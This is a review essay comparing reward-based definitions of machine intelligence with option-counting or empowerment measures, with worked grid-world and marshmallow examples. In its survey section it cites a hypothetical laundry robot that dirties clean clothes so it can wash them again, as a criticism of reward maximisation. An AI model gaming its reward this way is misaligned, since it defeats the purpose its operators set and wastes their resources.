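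Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, defend the stronger claim. They examined five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and concluded that to meet all five, an agent must have motivation and be able to predict, understand causes, and learn from experience. They include motivation because a system that only predicts has no reason to prefer one state to another. The goal may come from somebody else. In their view, an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could still be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively.

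An agent that maximises empowerment would arguably meet this requirement, because it ranks states with more options as better. It is goal-free only in the sense that nobody has given it a particular task. The two ideas can be close, as in Ma and Narayanan's example of a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. Money is valuable mainly because of what it lets its owner do later, so the agent achieves its goal by acquiring options.

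*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that working out which goals are worth pursuing could itself be a form of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's performance definition does not measure this ability, because the environment issues the rewards and an agent that decides they are not worth having can only lower its score. This omission matters if some final goals are better than others. But scoring the ability would require a standard for judging goals, which is harder to agree on than a set of tasks.

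*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed towards a goal. It also discusses how to tell having a goal from merely being able to achieve it. For example, the sitter gets full marks when the target is always the centre, but its behaviour alone does not show whether it wanted to be there. This is a problem for Legg and Hutter's remark that intelligence involves an objective the agent "actively pursues". It matters little for their formula, which adds up reward regardless of what the agent wanted.

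### The case for options when goals change

Defenders of option measures can answer Legg and Hutter by pointing out that goals change. An agent that does not yet know what it will need to do should preserve the resources and freedom of movement that most tasks require. Its success at its current task may be a poor predictor of how well it will handle later ones.

Adding a round to the grid example shows how much this consideration matters. Suppose that after the first four steps, somebody announces a second random target, and the agent has two steps to get there. If the first target is a corner, walking to it earns 1 but leaves the agent with a 24% chance of reaching the second target, compared with 52% if it stays at the centre. Given this difference of 28 percentage points, the agent should go to the corner unless the second reward is more than about 3.6 times as large as the first.

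An agent that maximises total reward makes this trade-off automatically, as AIXI does in the hall with eight doors. An agent that maximises only empowerment stays at the centre whether the second reward is a hundred times as large as the first or doesn't exist. The point about changing goals is therefore correct, but it is a better argument for testing agents on changing tasks than for dropping tasks from the definition.

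One practical example is a program for the board game Othello that Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, recalls writing in 1980. The program rated each position by a weighted sum of several features and learned the weights from experience. It improved greatly when he added a feature for the number of moves open to the program minus the number open to its opponent. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and people who played against it often had only one or two legal moves.

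This is good evidence that options help, and it shows that their value came from their effect on winning. The program learned from that effect how much weight to give available moves, and it would have given zero weight to a feature that had no effect. Hibbard therefore treats keeping options open as a means of maximising utility. The program also benefited from reducing its opponent's options, which a measure of its own options would not count unless the reduction affected what the program could do later.

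Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to do without goals in a different way. He counts the independent outputs a system can produce in response to different inputs, takes the logarithm and divides by the length of the system's description:

intelligence density = log N / C.

Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other more briefly. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. In a larger table, the length grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of outputs, so the density falls towards zero. A program that multiplies numbers of any length has a fixed description while the number of outputs grows, so its density rises without limit. Choi says that such a system "knows" its domain. This measure gives a low score to the gigantic look-up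 table that Legg and Hutter are willing to call intelligent.

Choi answers the objection that intelligence requires goals by saying that the formula measures the computing capacity that makes achieving goals possible. But the formula ignores whether outputs are correct, so a program that added 1 to every product would have almost the same density as one that multiplied properly. Choi accepts this and calls a system that generalises wrongly "poorly calibrated" rather than unintelligent. He also concedes that a truly random source technically meets his condition, and he uses correctness to decide whether a system's outputs serve a domain at all. Correctness is a standard of success, so the measure still needs a goal to distinguish intelligence from noise.

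Like empowerment, the density depends on the level of description. In Choi's example, a brain is one system if its outputs are taken to be sentences and another if they are taken to be folded proteins. He considers this dependence correct because intelligence always relates to some domain.

### When losing options is the intelligent choice

Many sensible actions reduce what an agent can do next. Marcus and Davis give two examples in their *New Yorker* critique of causal entropic forces (reposted on the blog phymath999, 2014). An ape that prefers grapes to cucumbers takes the grapes when offered both, rather than waiting forever to keep the choice open. People who marry restrict their options on purpose, but this does not make marriage irrational or unintelligent.

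A defender of the future-options definition can reply that eating keeps the ape alive, and a living ape has more possible futures than a starved one. Wissner-Gross and Freer's tool-use puzzle depends on a similar idea. This reply explains why the ape eats, but not why it chooses grapes if cucumbers would feed it equally well. The ape's preference for grapes is a goal, and counting its future options does not capture that goal.

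Marriage is harder to judge because the answer depends on which options the measure includes. Suppose a single person could marry any of eight people. If the description of the state lists only possible partners, the wedding reduces eight outcomes to one and removes 3 bits. If it also lists 16 homes that the couple can afford only together, the wedding raises the total to 4 bits. Marcus and Davis object to this flexibility, saying that the theory can be made to fit such cases only by changing what counts as an option in each one.

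The objection is strong, but performance definitions face a version of it. A marriage counts as intelligent under them only after someone has assigned rewards to married and single life, and people disagree about those rewards too. Still, a performance definition can at least represent the judgement that one future is worth more than many others, whereas a count of futures gives the one the person wants the same weight as any other.

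Delayed gratification shows the difference between the two kinds of definition more clearly. In a simple version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. A child with one marshmallow can eat it or keep it, which is 1 bit of options, and eating it leaves 0 bits. Waiting gives the child two marshmallows and three possibilities (eating none, one or both), or 1.58 bits. Waiting therefore scores higher under both kinds of definition. They differ once the second marshmallow arrives, because eating both brings the most reward but reduces the options to 0 bits. A child who only wanted options would never eat anything.

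*On the universal definition of intelligence* uses the same experiment to argue that reward-based definitions overvalue greedy agents, which take the most they can get at every stage. This is a fair criticism of a score that counts only the next reward, but universal intelligence counts the total, so the patient child scores higher. The paper also notes that a good final result may be due to luck instead of foresight. That is true of a single trial, but luck tends to even out over many environments.

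A designer could try to get the benefits of both approaches by adding an empowerment bonus to the reward. In the grid with only one target, walking to a corner earns a reward of 1 but lowers two-step empowerment by 1.12 bits. If the bonus is more than about 0.9 per bit, the agent will not go to the corner, even though no second task will follow. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* treats empowerment as a bonus for exploring and argues that the agent still behaves like AIXI in the limit. If that is right, the bonus affects how the agent learns but not its eventual behavior, and expected reward remains the standard for judging it.

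### How surveys judge the two families

Recent surveys of definitions discuss the performance family at length and mostly leave out the option family. This omission is only weak evidence against option measures, because their originators proposed them as motives or models of behaviour, not as scores. For example, Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) presented causal path entropy as a possible model of how intelligence develops rather than as a definition of it.

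*On the universal definition of intelligence* judges six definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the ordinary concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. The six define intelligence as IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximising rewards, adapting to environments, learning efficiently, and predicting. The paper groups Legg and Hutter's definition with Pei Wang's, under adapting to environments. It cites a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers in which 56% agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share among the nine definitions offered.

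It praises the definitions based on rewards and adaptation for their simplicity but finds serious faults in both. An agent that maximises reward may settle into any state that gives a high reward, like a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes so that it can wash them again. Comparing people with machines is also difficult, because a person may care more about enjoying a puzzle than about the score. The definition based on adaptation is too broad, since viruses that infect several species and tardigrades that survive freezing are highly adaptable but not intelligent.

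The tardigrade example is a stronger objection to the informal idea of adaptation than to Legg and Hutter's formula. A tough body helps in cold places, but it would bring little reward across all computable environments, most of which have nothing to do with temperature. Motivation is a more serious problem, because a person who finds a test boring may get a low score for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

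Option measures would do well on some of these points. Empowerment is exact, and a bored person has as much of it as a keen one. An agent that seeks empowerment would also leave a dark room where its actions did not affect what it sensed. The survey argues that an agent that only minimises surprise would have no reason to leave. But after leaving, the empowerment seeker would settle wherever it had the most options, as the sitter does at the centre of the grid. Empowerment is also very unlike the ordinary concept of intelligence, because people do not call someone intelligent merely for being in a strong position.

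The survey's preferred definition of intelligence combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from those predictions. The second part resembles a performance definition, since someone has to specify what counts as a benefit. The survey includes this part because prediction alone did not explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour.

Djordjevic is unusual in discussing universal intelligence and empowerment side by side, and finds both incomplete. Success across environments does not show whether the system's internal organisation produced it or it happened by accident. Empowerment is a general notion of control, but control alone is not enough. Djordjevic's own measure of useful information still requires someone to choose a standard of success. He points out that behavioural definitions depend on similar choices of tasks, rewards and starting assumptions, and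 says his proposal only makes this dependence explicit.
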